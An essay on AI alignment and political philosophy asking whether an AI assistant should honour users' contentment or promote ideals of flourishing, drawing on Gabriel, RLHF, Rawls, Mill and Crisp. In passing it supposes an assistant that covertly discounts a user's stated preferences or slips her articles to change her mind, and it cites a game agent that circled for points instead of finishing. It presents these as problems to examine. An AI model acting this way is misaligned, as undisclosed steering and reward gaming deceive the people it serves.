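# Should aligned AI respect ordinary contentment or promote ideals of flourishing?

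## The question, three test cases and the concepts needed

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical part, which is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which is what values or principles to encode. One normative dispute is about contentment, which means being satisfied with one's life and not wanting it to be very different. Many people are content with routine work, familiar company and easy pleasures. Developers could build an AI system that accepts what these people say about their lives, or one that promotes flourishing, which means living well by some standard beyond feeling satisfied.

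Political philosophers have long debated the same choice for governments. Defenders of neutrality hold that nobody should justify the use of power by claiming that one permissible way of life is better than another. Perfectionists hold that some lives are objectively better and, in politics, that a government may use its power to promote them. An AI assistant is not a government, so it is not obvious that either doctrine applies to it.

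Three invented people make the choice concrete. Each asks an AI assistant for help in keeping life as it is.

Ana works in the accounts office of a shipping firm. She has savings and good qualifications, and other employers would hire her. Last spring she turned down a promotion because it would have taken up her evenings, which she likes to spend quietly with friends or in front of the television. Her manager is about to offer the post again, and she asks the assistant for a friendly note declining it for good.

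Bea keeps house in the town where she was born. Schooling and paid work were never open to her. She says she is content, and she sounds it. She wants a plan for next month with the same cooking, cleaning and visits as last month.

Carl spends nearly all his free time watching short videos. He says he is happy, but sometimes, usually late at night, he wishes he could stop. He asks the assistant to find more channels like the ones he already watches.

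Ana is the hardest case for anyone who thinks an AI should look past what people say they want. She had alternatives, saw them up close, and has no conflicting desire. If her preference deserves less than full weight, the reason must lie in what she wants. Bea's wants may have shrunk to fit the options she had (philosophers call these adaptive preferences), so someone could doubt them without having any opinion about housework. Carl himself has doubts about what he wants.

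### Serving, discounting and changing a preference

The assistant could serve Ana and write the best note it can. It could try to change her, say by slipping an article about regretted careers into her reading every week. Doing that for her own good and without her consent is paternalism. Or it could discount her preference, which means giving it less weight than she does because of what she wants or how she came to want it.

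Discounting can change an assistant's recommendation even when the user's own ratings stay the same. Suppose Ana rates her evenings at 10 and the promotion at 6, and asks the assistant which to choose. An assistant that uses her ratings unchanged recommends the evenings. One that multiplies the value of quiet evenings by 0.5 because it considers them idle gets 5 against 6 and recommends the promotion. Any multiplier below 0.6 has the same effect. Unless the assistant discloses the multiplier, Ana will probably think the recommendation is based on her own wishes.

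Many things can be mistaken for discounting a preference. If Ana wrongly believes the new post means weekend work, telling her that it doesn't corrects a factual mistake. If her refusal would leave a colleague in serious trouble, the colleague's claim also counts, but hers counts no less because of it. A friend who argues with her openly for an hour and then helps with the note has tried to change her preference without discounting it.

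Carl's case is harder. An assistant that gives his wish to stop the same weight he gives it discounts nothing, even if it suggests a night off. It starts discounting when it treats the pleasure he reports as worth less because the videos are trivial or because an app's design produced the habit. Economists use "discounting" in a different sense, to mean valuing later rewards less than earlier ones. That sense may well describe Carl at one in the morning, and Gabriel lists a severe form of it among the reasons people choose what harms them.

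### Where the choice is made

It matters a good deal where a multiplier like the one above is applied. If it is applied in one reply, Ana can read the advice, disagree and ask again. If it is part of the training objective, which is what developers train the model to score well on, it skews the replies to everyone who resembles Ana, and nobody can detect this from a single conversation.

The question matters most in the large decisions that people may hand over to very capable systems, such as how to lay out a city or what its schools should teach. A planner that valued quiet evenings at half of what people say they are worth would build a different city, and Ana could not opt out by closing an app. Gabriel points out that systems working at superhuman speed may leave no time for continuous human direction, and so would need to decide well by default. Those defaults would include whatever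 the systems assume about a good evening.

Gabriel also distinguishes a minimalist aim for alignment, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which seeks the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. A minimalist can avoid judging what Ana's evenings are worth, but a maximalist has to make that judgment or explain why nobody should.

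### What makes a life go well

Whether Ana is missing anything depends on what wellbeing is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry defines it as what is ultimately good *for* a person, as opposed to good for others or as a means to something else. The entry sorts theories into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, and treats perfectionism as one explanation of why things belong on an objective list.

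**Pleasure.** Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity, so an evening of television is as good as an evening of Mozart if the pleasure is as long and as intense. John Stuart Mill added quality, and held that people who know both the higher and the lower pleasures will choose the higher, so a hedonist can also rank Mozart above television. The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked for the rest of their life. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

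**Desire satisfaction.** On this view a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The simple version runs into trouble quickly, and the repairs bear on all the cases here:

- Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for it every morning. If satisfied desires simply add up, addiction is good for you. The repair is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, which may be the kind of desire Carl has when he wishes he could stop.
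- An orphan raised as a monk chooses to stay in the monastery because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. The repair is to ask what he would want if he were fully informed. That may help with Bea, although her trouble was closed doors as much as missing knowledge.
- John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. The informed version implies that counting grass is the best life for her. Some philosophers accept this and others take it to refute the theory.

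Anyone who accepts the grass-counter's life will also accept Ana's. Someone who rejects the grass-counter's life can still accept Ana's, because her evenings include friends.

**Objective list theories** hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, benefit a person for reasons other than pleasure or satisfied desire. Critics call this élitist because it seems to imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Some list theorists respond with a hybrid theory, on which a listed good benefits someone only if it also brings them pleasure or satisfies a desire. A promotion that Ana would neither want nor enjoy would then not benefit her. Others accept the charge but reply that an élitist theory can still be true.

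**Perfectionism.** As a theory of wellbeing, perfectionism holds that things are good for people because they develop human nature, for instance the capacity to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) also describes a version that identifies goods worth pursuing without appealing to human nature. On both versions, some ways of living lack value for human beings "even if they are fully embraced". But perfectionists need not think there is only one best life. Friendship and understanding, for example, may both be objective goods, with no common scale for ranking a life rich in one against a life rich in the other. So a perfectionist may think well of Ana's life, depending on which goods they recognize and how much of those goods a good life needs.

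None of these theories determines what an AI should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on wellbeing points out that someone can hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still accept a strict liberal ban on interfering with anyone for their own good, and on some readings Mill did roughly that. Getting from "Ana's life could be better" to "the assistant should nudge her" takes a further argument about who may act on such a judgement.

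### What an AI might serve

An alignment target is whatever developers train an AI system to serve. Gabriel lists six, mainly with one person and one AI in mind. The last column below applies each to Ana.

| Target | What the AI does | Room to discount Ana's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | None |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | None, though it has to interpret her |
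| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | None in principle, some in the guesswork |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Only where she has a fact or an inference wrong |
| Interest or wellbeing | What is objectively best for her | Yes; how much depends on the theory of wellbeing |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that | Depends on the values, and some forbid it |

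Few researchers want an AI that follows instructions literally. Gabriel illustrates the problem with King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle endlessly for points instead of finishing the race. An assistant that serves the user's intentions avoids this problem. It would see that Ana wants to stay on good terms with her manager and would write accordingly, but its role would still not include asking whether she should want the job.

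Revealed preferences are a less safe guide for Ana than her earlier refusal of the post suggests, because, as Gabriel notes, many different sets of goals fit any observed behaviour. Her refusal fits both a love of quiet evenings and a fear of failing in a harder job. If a system's designers assumed that fear is the more common motive, the system would discount her preference even though they claimed it only read it. Carl has the opposite problem, because his behaviour shows that he watches the videos but not that he wishes to stop.

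Informed preferences, a kind of idealised preference, are what a person would want if they were better informed or more reflective. On the ordinary reading, a system that followed them would respect Ana's choice, because she knows what she turned down. Gabriel cites David Hume's point that full information and sound means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal. Some philosophers also require that a rational person's goal be worth having, which rules out giving up health and friends to spend a life counting grass. This stronger reading would let a system overrule Ana by claiming that she would choose differently if she were fully rational. Gabriel calls this reading contested and indeterminate, and looks for targets that people disagree about less.

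Wellbeing is supposed to be one of those. Gabriel argues that most people accept a core that includes health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. That seems right, but Ana has everything in the core. The dispute over her is about whether a good life also needs ambition, achievement or demanding pleasures, and people don't agree on that. A system aligned to the core would write her note, but one aligned to a longer list might not.

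The last target, values, is compatible with either respecting contentment or promoting an ideal of flourishing. A developer could adopt Mill's harm principle, under which people may do as they wish unless they harm others, and so rule out discounting in cases like Ana's. Another could adopt an ideal of human excellence. Gabriel favours a values target built from principles, but thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can all regard as fair, drawing partly on Rawls.

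### How people's judgements of answers train a model

Developers cannot write any of these targets directly into a language model. Much of their training data consists of judgments about answers, and the classic way to use these is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model on good examples of questions and answers, so that it responds to a request instead of just continuing the text. Second, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and use the choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a single score. The usual version takes the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 to be 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and training adjusts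 the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance, while adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Third, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. AI models now do part of the comparing, sometimes guided by a written list of principles called a constitution, because a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison costs less than a cent. RLHF is now only one stage of training, alongside others such as practice on problems with checkable answers.

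This process uses preferences about answers, which are easy to confuse with preferences about one's life, such as Ana's. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that most widely deployed systems rest on the assumption that an AI that behaves as people prefer also behaves in line with their values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that the theory behind this approach does not specify which preferences are acceptable, and that it is unclear what serving one person means when that person's preferences conflict across contexts, as Carl's do.

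Ana's case raises a more mundane difficulty. Labellers who will never meet her compare two drafts of a note like hers, and in the standard set-up each episode consists of one prompt and one answer, so nothing that happens to her afterwards affects the score. Suppose most labellers prefer the draft that ends by hoping the post will come up again next year. The model then learns to include that hope for everyone who asks for such a note, even though no one decided that a promotion is worth more than a quiet evening.

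## Rawls: why power should not rank ways of life

Suppose someone with power correctly believes that a promotion is worth more than a quiet evening. John Rawls (1921–2002), the American philosopher who made the best-known case for neutrality, thought that being right would not justify using that power to act on the belief.

Rawls reached this view while accepting that some lives are better than others. "Comparisons of intrinsic value can obviously be made," he wrote in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). He also said that people's lives differ vastly in value when measured by the excellence of what they do. So he could have thought Ana's evenings rather poor. His claim was about what can justify political power, and over his career he gave two main arguments for it.

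### Choosing principles without knowing one's own aims

In the first argument, people choose the basic principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. The veil hides each person's class, talents and conception of the good, meaning their view of what makes a life worth living. They know they have some religious, moral or cultural aims and that other people's aims differ, but they don't know what any of these aims are. Rawls calls this set-up the original position.

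Now someone proposes that society should maximise human excellence in art, science and culture. Anyone who agreed would be risking their freedom, because officials might restrict it in favour of aims ranked above their own. For example, a believer could lose the right to a form of worship that counts as crude by this standard. Rawls concludes that the people choosing can't take that risk and would settle on the greatest equal liberty for everyone.

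They still need some way to tell who is badly off. Rawls uses primary goods, which are things it is rational to want whatever else one wants: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. If a colleague of Ana's took a post like the one she refused, an index of primary goods would record the colleague's higher salary and show that the two have the same liberties and much the same opportunities. It would not record how either of them spends a Tuesday night. A government can therefore find out who is disadvantaged without ranking anybody's way of life.

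Rawls's argument depends heavily on how he sets up the choice. He accepts that people who already recognised a duty to cultivate knowledge and the arts would choose differently, and a perfectionist may ask why the veil should hide what is really worth doing. He also admits that moderate perfectionism, which treats excellence as one consideration among several, is hard to argue against. On this view, once basic needs are met, a government might spend some money on high culture even though most people would enjoy something else more. Rawls replies that standards of excellence are imprecise outside the traditions that use them, and that people who apply them to public questions tend to bring in their personal tastes. His example is the claim that certain sexual relationships are degrading and that the law should ban them for the sake of the people involved. He thought people make that argument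 when they can't show that anyone's rights are at stake.

Rawls still does not count every want. A majority might hate a minority's religious practices so intensely that it wants them stopped even in private. A utilitarian who adds up satisfactions has to include that want in the sum. Rawls gives it no value, because satisfying it would violate equal liberty. He would set the multiplier from Ana's case at zero for wants that conflict with justice, but he would never lower it because a want is idle or vulgar.

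### Why reasonable people disagree about the good

Rawls later came to think that a theory of justice should not rest on any one philosophy of life, including a liberal one. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains, he recast his work in *Political Liberalism* (1993) to allow for an effectively permanent variety of worldviews. The new argument starts from two abilities that he calls the moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. Anyone who has both to the minimum degree needed for cooperation is a free and equal citizen, however well or badly they use them.

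When people use these powers in a free society, they end up with different comprehensive doctrines. A comprehensive doctrine is a religious, philosophical or moral view about what has value in life generally and not only in politics. Catholicism is one and utilitarianism is another. Some of the disagreement comes from ignorance or selfishness, but Rawls thought that much of it would survive among people who were informed and sincere. He called the reasons the burdens of judgement, and most of them turn up in any argument about Ana's promotion:

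- The evidence about what makes people happy is complicated and points in different directions.
- People who agree on which considerations matter can weigh them differently.
- Words like "fulfilment" are vague, so there are borderline cases.
- Experience shapes judgement. Someone whose father worked himself ill will see Ana's refusal differently from someone whose mother never had such an offer.
- There are real values on both sides, and no life has room for all of them.

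Political power is coercive, it belongs to all citizens jointly, and most of them were born under it and can't easily leave. So in *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) holds that on fundamental matters, those who use this power must offer reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He calls this the criterion of reciprocity. Reasons that others can merely understand don't meet it. Michael Servetus, who was burned for heresy in Calvin's Geneva, could understand why Calvin wanted him executed, but he could not reasonably be expected to accept those reasons as a free and equal citizen.

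If those premises hold, a reason that depends on one comprehensive doctrine can't justify using power on fundamental matters over people who reasonably reject it. This applies to a doctrine on which ambition is better than ease, even if that doctrine is true.

Rawls argues that citizens with different doctrines can still reach an overlapping consensus, in which they support the same principles of justice for reasons drawn from their own doctrines. He gives the example of the Catholic Church, which committed itself to religious freedom at the Second Vatican Council in 1965. The Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray described the Church's older position as freedom for the Church where Catholics were a minority and privilege where they were a majority. Under that position, Catholic support for religious freedom would last only while Catholics were a minority. The Council instead based religious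 freedom on human dignity, a reason that applies whether Catholics are a minority or a majority. A follower of Mill can support the same freedom because it lets people develop their individuality, without agreeing with the Church about much else.

Rawls limits the requirement to give shared reasons to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. It applies to judges, officials and candidates for office. He thinks ordinary citizens should vote as if they were legislators bound by it, but that the law should not force them to. It does not apply to churches, universities or newspapers, so a columnist is free to write that people like Ana are wasting their lives. Whether an AI assistant is more like a judge or a columnist is a question for later.

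### What neutrality rules out

According to *Neutrality* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015), people commonly read Rawls as committed to government neutrality about the best kind of life because the veil of ignorance is so central to his argument. Rawls thought the word "neutrality" unfortunate because some of its connotations were misleading and others suggested principles that no government could follow. He distinguished three possible meanings of it.

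| Kind of neutrality | What it would require | Rawls's position |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Justifying decisions without any moral values, or only with thin ones such as impartiality | Does not claim it: treating citizens as free and equal is a substantive moral commitment |
| Aim | Not acting in order to favour one permissible way of life over another | Accepts it |
| Effect | Leaving every way of life as easy to follow, and as popular, as it would otherwise be | Rejects it as impossible |

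In the second row, the word "permissible" excludes from protection any way of life that requires violating other people's rights. As an example of the third row, if a country teaches every child about freedom of conscience at school, some children in a strict sect will leave it. The lessons are still neutral in aim if the government gives them to teach children their rights as future citizens, not to shrink the sect.

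Neutrality of aim also allows some ideas of the good into politics. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) lists five that his theory uses. These include primary goods and the political virtues, such as tolerance and fairness, which a government may encourage because democratic citizenship depends on them.

Michael Sandel (1994) challenged the first row of the table in a review also titled *Political Liberalism*. He recalled Stephen Douglas, Abraham Lincoln's opponent, who wanted national policy to take no side on the morality of slavery for the sake of social peace. Sandel asked how a political liberal can oppose slavery without assuming some comprehensive moral view. Rawls would reply that nobody could offer a slave a reason for slavery that the slave might accept as a free and equal person. That seems to me the right reply for him to give, but it works only for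 people who already regard everyone as free and equal.

The rule is also hard to apply to aims, because officials can hide them or have several at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers therefore apply the rule to a policy's public justification instead. But a government could still promote one religion and justify it on the neutral ground that a shared religion keeps the peace. To rule this out, defenders of neutrality can require neutral means as well as a neutral justification.

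### The surfers off Malibu

A government can leave people free to live an easy life without paying for it. In the same 1988 article, Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim on public funds. He suggested counting leisure as a primary good. Someone who chooses not to work when work is available has perhaps eight more free hours a day than a worker on the lowest wage. Rawls proposed treating those hours as equal to the worst-off's whole share of primary goods, so the surfer would not count as disadvantaged.

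Rawls's refusal to support surfers with public money favours people who like working, as surfers might complain, but he never promised neutrality of effect. He refuses them the money because other people would have to earn it, and he would equally refuse it to a violinist who turned down paid work to practise.

Rawls also says that a government may not subsidise opera, theatre or universities at other people's expense on the ground that they are intrinsically valuable. It may subsidise them if doing so supports equal liberty or the long-term interests of the least advantaged. Citizens who want more can agree to tax themselves for it, for whatever reasons they like. Ana asks for much less than the surfers do, since she pays for her evenings from her own salary.

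### The grass-counter and the Aristotelian Principle

Rawls also held that a person's good is set by the plan of life they would choose after careful deliberation, with accurate knowledge of how it would turn out. The grass-counter comes from his discussion of this theory. In the original version, the man enjoys nothing except counting grass, and Rawls says that this definition of a person's good "forces us to admit" that counting grass really is the man's good.

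Faced with a man who enjoys only counting blades of grass, Rawls would first try other explanations, for instance that the man became afraid of company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. A rational plan for the man centres on counting grass only if it is his nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change that. So Rawls leaves room for asking how someone came to want what they want, but he rules out inferring from an activity's triviality that it can't be good for the person.

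A few pages earlier, though, Rawls introduces the Aristotelian Principle, which seems to support the opposite view. It holds that, other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the ability develops or the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. Rawls pictures activities in chains, where each step uses all the skills of the step before and some new ones, and he thinks people tend to move up whichever chains they are on. They stop when the strain of learning more outweighs the extra enjoyment, or when going further would take time and energy they need for a chain they care about more. That is why hardly anyone makes an elaborate ritual of tying their shoes, although a prisoner with little else to do might.

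The principle doesn't show that Ana was wrong to refuse the move from accounts to accounts management, even if it suggests she would enjoy the more complex work more. It describes a tendency, which other inclinations can outweigh. It orders activities only within a chain, so it gives no way to compare bookkeeping with friendship. It also allows for Ana's decision to stop moving up at work because the next step would have taken up her evenings.

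More fundamentally, the principle is a claim about what people enjoy, and Rawls's definition of a person's good doesn't depend on it. He uses the grass-counter to show that if the principle is false of someone, their own rational plan still determines their good. The principle can give an adviser a reason to ask Ana whether she might come to like the new job. But once she has answered, a generalisation about most people is poor evidence against what she knows about herself.

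Rawls thought that a society with no room for complex activities would leave its members bored and listless. That is a good reason to provide schools and interesting work, because people tend to want these things when they can have them, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to take them up.

### Self-respect, earned or not

Rawls called self-respect perhaps the most important primary good. He meant a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, and confidence in one's ability to do so. Without it, he wrote, nothing may seem worth doing. People get it partly from activities that draw on their abilities and partly from the appreciation of others they esteem. One community that shares their interests is normally enough to provide that appreciation, regardless of how much its members achieve by some absolute standard.

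If a government officially ranked some citizens' pursuits as second-rate, those citizens might find it harder to believe in what they were doing, which could undermine their self-respect. Rawls therefore wanted citizens not to rank one another's ways of life for political purposes. He called this "democracy in judging each other's aims" the foundation of self-respect in a just society.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two perfectionist replies. Matthew Kramer argues that people can also draw self-respect from what their society achieves, so a government that promotes excellence may raise self-respect overall. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a country that funds an orchestra and one that tells television watchers to improve themselves. Steven Wall argues that people have an interest in *merited* self-respect, and that they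 want their lives to be worthwhile rather than merely to feel sure that they are.

Wall is right that most people would not want to be confident about a worthless life. But if Ana's evenings are worthwhile, her self-respect is already merited, and Wall's reply gives no reason to disturb her. The reply counts against her only if someone has first shown that her life lacks value, which was the original dispute. Rawls's argument is not decisive either. It shows that ranking lives can do harm, but a perfectionist can accept this and weigh the harm against the good that ranking does.

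### Respecting people's reasoning or respecting their views

A different argument for neutrality appeals to respect for persons. Charles Larmore, one of its main defenders, holds that respecting people means engaging their capacity to think and act on reasons, and that political principles should be as justifiable to them as to those who impose them. Everyone in the debate says they favour respect, but they disagree about what it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two readings.

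On one reading, a government should respect people's power of *reasoning*, including their ability to examine and change their conception of the good. This doesn't require the government to be neutral, because a government that promotes a sound ideal and openly explains why it is sound treats its citizens as people who can follow an argument.

On the other reading, a government must respect the *views* people hold, sound or not, if they hold them reasonably and the views are part of their sense of who they are, on the grounds that people build their lives around such views and belittling the view belittles the person. This supports neutrality, but how widely depends on what "reasonably" means. If it means that someone would keep the view after learning more and reflecting critically, many sincere views fail, and a government could work against them without disrespect. If any effort to find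 meaning in life counts as reasonable, nearly every view passes, including one built on astrology. But then the protection has little to do with people's capacity to reason, which was supposed to be the basis for respecting them.

A monk's faith meets the condition about identity because it is part of who he is. Ana likes her evenings, but she might not say that they define her, and Carl would surely not say that of his videos. On this reading, a government owes more restraint to the devout than to the merely contented, so anyone who wants to protect ordinary contentment needs a better argument.

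Jonathan Quong, whose *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011) revived the Rawlsian position, makes an argument that doesn't rely on identity. He argues that when a government steers adults towards better pursuits, it presumes that they are not fully capable of forming, pursuing and revising a conception of the good. This presumption denies them equal moral status, whether or not the steering limits their freedom. The argument fits Ana well because it doesn't depend on how deeply she cares about her evenings. Perfectionists answer that people can make mistakes without being anyone's inferior. Governments already assume that citizens make mistakes about justice, and they enforce disputed laws on people who think those laws are unjust.

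### Why treat justice differently from the good?

That answer leads to the asymmetry objection, which McDevitt (2016), in *An Argument for Anti-Perfectionism*, thinks every defence of neutrality must meet. Citizens disagree about justice as well as about the good, and the burdens of judgement seem to explain both disagreements. Why may a government act on a contested judgement about fair taxation but not on a contested judgement about flourishing? Scepticism about the good doesn't answer the objection. Brian Barry argued that nobody can be certain enough of any conception of the good to base policy on it, but McDevitt points out that similar doubts apply to conceptions of justice.

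Quong replies that disagreements about justice differ in kind from disagreements about the good. Reasonable citizens, as he defines them, all accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. When they argue about taxes, they disagree about what follows from that premise, so the losing side can still recognise the winning side's reasons as reasons. People who disagree about the good may share no such premise. If one person values a life of prayer because God commands it and another values worldly achievement, a law based on either view may give the other person nothing they can recognise as a reason.

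McDevitt objects that this works only because Quong has idealised the citizens. Many real people don't accept the shared starting point, and their disagreements about justice can be fundamental too. Rawls openly made the same idealisation. McDevitt also opposes perfectionism, but prefers to understand justice as constraints that people *could* agree on. McDevitt argues that they could not agree in the same way on judgements about the good, because those depend on metaphysical commitments.

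A second difficulty for Quong is that some disagreements about the good do have shared premises. Ana and her sister may both value friendship, rest and useful work, and disagree only about whether Ana has the balance right. Quong's distinction gives no reason to keep a government out of that argument.

*A Theory of Justice* may offer a better reply. People make conflicting claims on one another, and a society needs a common way to settle them. It has to set a tax rate, for example. But Rawls wrote that there is no urgency about reaching a public judgement on what is good for a particular individual. Ana and her sister can disagree for thirty years without anyone else having to rule on it. This reply does not depend on idealised citizens. It is strongest for private choices like Ana's and weaker for collective ones, because a town choosing between a concert hall and a football ground has to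 pick one.

### Ana, Bea and Carl

Neutrality gives a clear answer for **Ana**. She has her liberties and a fair chance at other jobs, she supports herself, and her choice wrongs nobody. Her idle evenings are no reason for a government to make that choice harder. Friends may still give their opinion, and she does nothing wrong if she ignores it. Rawls says good advisers consider the choice by imagining that they have the other person's aims. An adviser who did this would probably help Ana write the note.

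**Bea**'s case is different because schooling and paid work are closed to her, not because she keeps house. In discussing women's traditional work in the family, Rawls distinguishes two senses in which a choice can be voluntary. A choice is voluntary in the weaker sense if it is rational in the circumstances, even unfair ones, and in the stronger sense if the circumstances are also fair. Bea's life may be voluntary in the weaker sense, but it can't be in the stronger one. Her contentment doesn't cancel the injustice, because her society owes her fair opportunity whether or not she misses it.

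The remedy is to make other ways of life available to Bea. Rawls rejects making couples share housework equally by law, and he accepts that many women might go on living as Bea does once the conditions were fair. He does suggest that the law should count a wife's work in raising children as entitling her to an equal share of her husband's income during the marriage. None of this implies that Bea should live differently. We can use neutrality to identify what is wrong with her situation, but not to decide how much weight her present wishes deserve.

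**Carl** gets some protection too. A neutral government could not justify a tax on short videos by calling them trivial. It could act against an app that deceives its users or obstructs their attempts to quit, because the same objection would apply if the app showed lectures on Kant.

Neutrality doesn't require anyone to ignore Carl's late-night wish to stop, either. Rawls thought that a person can affirm a rational plan at each point in life, so that the self at one time has no complaint against the self at another. Carl at one in the morning has a complaint against Carl at nine. It may be a passing mood or what he would conclude if he thought about it properly, and Rawls's theory can't settle which without Carl. But an adviser who asks him about it, and suggests a night off if he says he means it, is relying on his aims and doesn't have to rank videos below anything else.

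## The case that a contented life can still be a poor one

Rawls would not let a government rank Ana's evenings below a promotion, even if the ranking were correct. Other philosophers have asked whether such a ranking could be correct, and several have argued that a person can be entirely content and still live badly. If they are right, an adviser who assumes that contented people are living well will sometimes help them live worse than they could.

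### Haydn and the oyster

The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp (1997) illustrated the problem with a story. BLTC Research reprints it on a utilitarian website as *Haydn and the Oyster*. You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you a choice of two. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and will die at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, which feels only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

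On Bentham's view, you should choose the oyster's life if it is long enough. If only intensity and duration matter, enough small pleasures will outweigh any large one. Suppose that a day of Haydn's life is worth 10,000 days of the oyster's. Haydn lived for 77 years, so the oyster's life would be worth more after 770,000 years. Yet many people say they would choose Haydn's life however long the oyster lived. If they are right, a painless, mildly pleasant life can last for ever and still be worse than a short one that contains better things.

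Some people do accept the oyster at some length, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the story is no knockdown argument. The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted it in 1927, when he compared a million years of the richest human life with a much longer "oyster-like" one. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, thinks McTaggart was wrong and considers four explanations of the mistake:

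- The oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts. It has a good now and another good later, but never more good over time.
- The oyster's pleasure stops being good for it after a while, even though it goes on feeling pleasant.
- Each extra day adds less than the one before. If the first day adds 1, the second ½ and the third ¼, the total never reaches 2, and any human life worth more than 2 stays ahead for ever.
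- Human goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure. In the same way, a student who writes a few A papers is better than one who writes any number of C papers.

The first explanation doesn't apply to Ana, who remembers last Friday and looks forward to the next one. The second and third might seem to count against anybody with a routine, but they would count just as much against a manager's two-hundredth budget meeting. Only the fourth, which Kraut favours, could put Ana's pleasures permanently below someone else's. Kraut says we don't need to explain why no amount of the lower good can equal the higher one, because our experience of the great human goods makes it self-evident. That may be a good enough answer for the oyster, but it isn't for quiet evenings, because people who have experienced both quiet evenings and demanding careers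 disagree about which are better.

### Mill's competent judges

Mill thought that experience could settle such disagreements. His contemporary Thomas Carlyle had called utilitarianism a philosophy for swine, because it seemed to treat the pleasures of sex and poetry as equal. Mill answered that one pleasure is higher in quality than another if all or almost all people who know both well prefer it, even though it brings more discontent, and "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure".

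Crisp reads this as a claim about discontinuity, meaning that some finite amount of the higher pleasure is worth more than any amount of the lower. Haydn's pleasure from one afternoon conducting a symphony at his Oxford degree ceremony could therefore be worth more than all the pleasure the oyster will ever feel. It makes no sense to ask how much more, because the two pleasures can't be measured in the same unit.

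Mill also argued that people confuse contentment with happiness. In his view, a creature with few capacities has the best chance of satisfying them all, while a more gifted one will always notice what is missing. He therefore thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. On this view, Ana's contentment is no evidence that her life is going well, since she might be content because she asks for so little.

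A pleasure is higher or lower only relative to some other pleasure. Crisp would not give up the taste of a particular café's cappuccino for any amount of scratching an itch, which makes the coffee a higher pleasure, but he would not give up reading philosophy for any amount of the coffee, which makes it a lower one. It is also unclear where the break between higher and lower comes. If we line up experiences from the most bodily to the most intellectual, each only slightly different from its neighbour, then at some point a tiny step has to make an infinite difference in value. Mill could avoid this by saying that Haydn's life is only thousands of times better than the oyster's, but then a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's.

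Critics have also long argued that Mill can't be a hedonist and still hold that no amount of a lower pleasure could match a higher one. If poetry is better because it is more pleasant, enough of a lower pleasure should match it. If it is better for some other reason, such as nobility, then pleasure is not the only good and Mill is no longer a hedonist. Crisp defends Mill by suggesting that the nature of an experience can itself affect how pleasant it is. But he admits that if nobility can add value to a pleasure, it is hard to see why it couldn't add value to an experience that nobody enjoys.

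Twenty years later, Crisp returned to the question with the neuroscientist Kringelbach. In *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* (Crisp and Kringelbach, 2017), they reasoned that if there were two kinds of pleasantness, one would expect two kinds of brain activity behind them. But in imaging studies, food, sex, drugs, friends and music all activate overlapping networks, which suggests that the brain adds the same pleasure to very different experiences. The evidence is incomplete, and they allow that thinking might transform a pleasure in ways that scans don't yet show. So far, it counts against the idea that opera is better than lemonade *as pleasure*, but not against valuing opera for other reasons.

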